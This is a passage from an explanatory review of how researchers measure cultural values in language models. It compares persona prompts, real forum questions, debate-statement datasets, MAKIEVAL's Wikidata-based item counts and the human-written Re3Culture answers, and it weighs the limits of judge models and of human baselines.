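The scores miss some features of the text. Llama 3 used "comrade" in most of its answers when answering as a Russian, and it invented an Armenian proverb. Command R+, also answering as a Russian, advised a user to give up "weak American social media platforms" and drink vodka with friends, and it wrote some of its French answers in a mock accent. Gemma never mentioned the country. A caricature and a thoughtful answer get the same score if they recommend the same option, so someone has to read the answers as well as score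 them.

The persona prompt may have encouraged these caricatures by telling the model to be "proudly and thoroughly" of its nationality. It also assigns the nationality to the adviser rather than the person asking, and advice from a model playing an Italian is not necessarily what an Italian user needs.

### Real questions from a forum

Real requests for advice avoid some of the artificiality. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an online forum and put them to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 13 languages. They did not score the answers on Hofstede's dimensions, but their comparison matters to anyone who wants to.

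For each language except English, the researchers obtained answers in two ways. In the first, the model read and answered the question in that language, and the researchers had the answer translated into English. In the second, the model answered in English while playing a native speaker of that language. The role-played answers used more words associated with friendliness and support than the translated ones, but they addressed the other person's feelings less and gave less concrete guidance.

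The recommended action also changed in a separate task, where the models had to choose between confrontation, withdrawal and a less direct approach such as mediation. With personas, the models chose confrontation more often, and the less direct approach less often, than when they worked in the language itself. When a user complained that her boyfriend always answers criticism with "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5 chose the less direct approach when working in Korean but confrontation when playing a Korean speaker in English.

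A judge looking for collectivism or masculinity could easily score these two answers differently, although both are supposed to represent Korean speakers. Translation may explain part of the difference in style, since only one set of answers was translated. Won and Hu warn that their results describe how models respond to prompts, not how Koreans give advice. Researchers would need answers from actual speakers to find out which method is more accurate.

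### Statements from an online debate

*Sociocultural Statements*, the dataset behind *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, also uses material that people wrote for other purposes. The researchers collected 1,534 debates from Kialo, a website for structured arguments, and kept the 776 with at least three votes. Four models then classified each opening statement as relevant or irrelevant to each of Hofstede's dimensions, once in English and once in Chinese. A statement counted as relevant if at least four of the eight classifications were positive, which left 281 statements.

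The same models rated agreement with each statement from −2 (the low end of the dimension) to +2 (the high end), and the researchers took the median rating. For example, agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory counts as −2 on individualism. Disagreement gets the opposite score.

These four models were also the ones being tested. Using one shared set of labels does not obviously favour any of them, but it means the scores reflect how the models themselves apply Hofstede's dimensions.

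Four people checked the labels for 56 of the statements. They confirmed the models' positive decisions about relevance in about 95 per cent of cases, but did not check the statements that the models had rejected. They agreed less about what the statements meant. On individualism, power distance and masculinity, two people's ratings differed by an average of about 1.2 points on a scale from −2 to +2. The median of their ratings was closer to the models' median, differing by 0.33 to 0.59 points on average. The researchers see the disagreement as a sign of legitimate cultural variety. But if people from different backgrounds disagree about what agreeing with a statement shows, a model's agreement is weak evidence of its values.

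Some labels also misrepresent the dimensions. Agreeing that health workers must have a flu vaccination counts towards uncertainty avoidance, which the paper describes as risk aversion, although Hofstede warned against equating the two. The paper's table of definitions lists immediate gratification as the positive end of long-term orientation, but its example gives +2 to support for renewable energy. One of the power distance statements asks whether to abolish the American Electoral College, and a model's view on this may reflect American party politics more than hierarchy.

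The number of statements per dimension ranges from 116 for individualism to 24 for long-term orientation. On a statement labelled +2, a change from "disagree" to "agree" raises the model's score by 4 points before averaging. For long-term orientation, that one change raises the average by 0.17, while the average gap between the American and Chinese models was 0.23.

### Knowledge of a culture is not its values

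For *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had seven models write texts of about 50 words on everyday subjects, such as a person from China having dinner. The test covers 13 languages, 19 countries and regions, and six topics: food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport. GPT-4o-mini extracts the things each text mentions, rather than acting as a judge that infers values. A program then looks these things up in Wikidata, a public database that gives each item the same code in every language, so "Peking duck" counts as the same dish in English and Chinese without translation.

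The researchers then calculate four measures:

- Granularity: how specific the items are, so that a named dish scores higher than "vegetables".
- Diversity: how many different items the texts mention.
- Culture specificity: the share of items that come from the country in the prompt.
- Culture consensus: the overlap between the items mentioned in two languages, divided by all the items mentioned in either.

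Suppose a model writes about an American reading a favourite book. Its English texts mention *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *The Great Gatsby*, and its German texts mention *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*. Diversity is 2 in English and 3 in German. Specificity is 1 in English but two thirds in German, because *The Hobbit* is British. One of the four books appears in both languages, so consensus is 0.25.

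Zhao and colleagues found that the models tended to show more cultural awareness in English. This finding concerns the models' knowledge, not values such as individualism or power distance. A model can also get a perfect specificity score by relying on stereotypes, for example by mentioning Peking duck whenever it writes about a Chinese person. But people can check which items a text mentions far more easily than whether it expresses a 5 or a 6 on a value scale.

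### Texts written by people

None of the tests of values above includes people's answers to the same tasks. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (October 2026) provides some of this missing data. For its dataset, Re3Culture, more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore completed the VSM 2013 and a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values. They also wrote over 6,000 answers to culturally sensitive questions and ranked the values behind each answer.

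The participants chose questions from a prepared list and could answer only those they rated at least 4 for importance to their culture, distinctiveness and realism. They gave two sets of answers, one with their own views and one with the views they thought their community expected. Models playing members of these cultures generally came closer to the expected views than to the personal ones. A tester therefore has to decide which set of answers a persona should match.

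The data suggest that a person's values depend on the subject. On law and social justice, participants gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction, but on personal life choices they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity. People's answers to the Schwartz questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a particular situation only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This suggests that a questionnaire score may be a poor guide to the advice someone would give, although the figure does not apply to Hofstede's dimensions, which were never meant to describe individuals.

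Free text has limits too. A judge model found that 95 per cent of the written answers fitted the values their writers had listed. Only 35 per cent of all answers also showed the order of importance clearly, and in the other 60 per cent the judge could not tell which value came first. Two participants, one from Singapore and one from China, both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared about accuracy and the second about social order. Scoring only their recommendations would give both the same score.

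Asking people which answer they prefer doesn't solve this. In an older collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, only 11 per cent of users' explanations for their preferences mentioned agreement with their values, while 56 per cent mentioned helpfulness.

Re3Culture is not yet a complete baseline for Hofstede tests. It covers four Asian cultures, which is too few for a rank correlation, and has no American answers for comparison. GPT-5.2 helped select the questions, partly by keeping those on which models playing different cultures gave different answers. A test based on these questions could therefore make models seem more sensitive to culture than they usually are. Participants also picked their own questions, so two communities' answers may differ partly because they answered different questions.

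### Choosing between the methods

| Tasks | What gets a score | Amount of work | Repetition | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-GLOBE's open situations | The text | 7,200 answers and 28,800 judge ratings | One answer per situation | GLOBE survey scores |
| Two-sided advice requests | The option chosen | About 90,000 answers, before rewording | Five rewordings | Published country scores |
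| Debate statements | Agreement or disagreement | About 100,000 requests, including labelling | Most frequent of five answers | Published country scores |
| Forum questions | Style, guidance and recommended action | 2,400 answers per model and language | Not a main focus | None |
| Short texts about daily life | Items mentioned | 500 texts per model, language, topic and country | Included in the 500 texts | None, with Wikidata as the reference |
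| Re3Culture | Ranked values and written answers | More than 700 participants | Several questions per person | People's own answers |

The forum questions are the most realistic tasks for a model, because people asked them. The debate statements are also genuine, but few users ask an assistant to agree or disagree with a political claim. GPT-4 generated most of LLM-GLOBE's situations, but they cover each dimension equally.

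Scores based on a choice are the easiest to reproduce. Kharchenko and colleagues found that rewording their requests had no significant effect on the answers. Scores based on judges can change when a company updates or withdraws the judge model, even if the tested answers stay the same. Testers should therefore save every answer and rating so that others can rescore the same texts with a different judge. Because LLM-GLOBE collects only one answer per situation, testers can't distinguish a model's preference in that situation from chance.

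The human comparison is the weakest part of every test that scores models on Hofstede's or GLOBE's dimensions. A tester could improve it by giving 20 situations to 100 people in each of ten countries, matched for age, education and occupation, which would produce 20,000 short texts. The tester would mix these with the models' answers and have the same judges score everything without knowing who wrote what. Errors that the judges make equally for all countries would cancel out in comparisons between countries, but people would still need to rate a sample of answers in every language to detect errors that affect only one.
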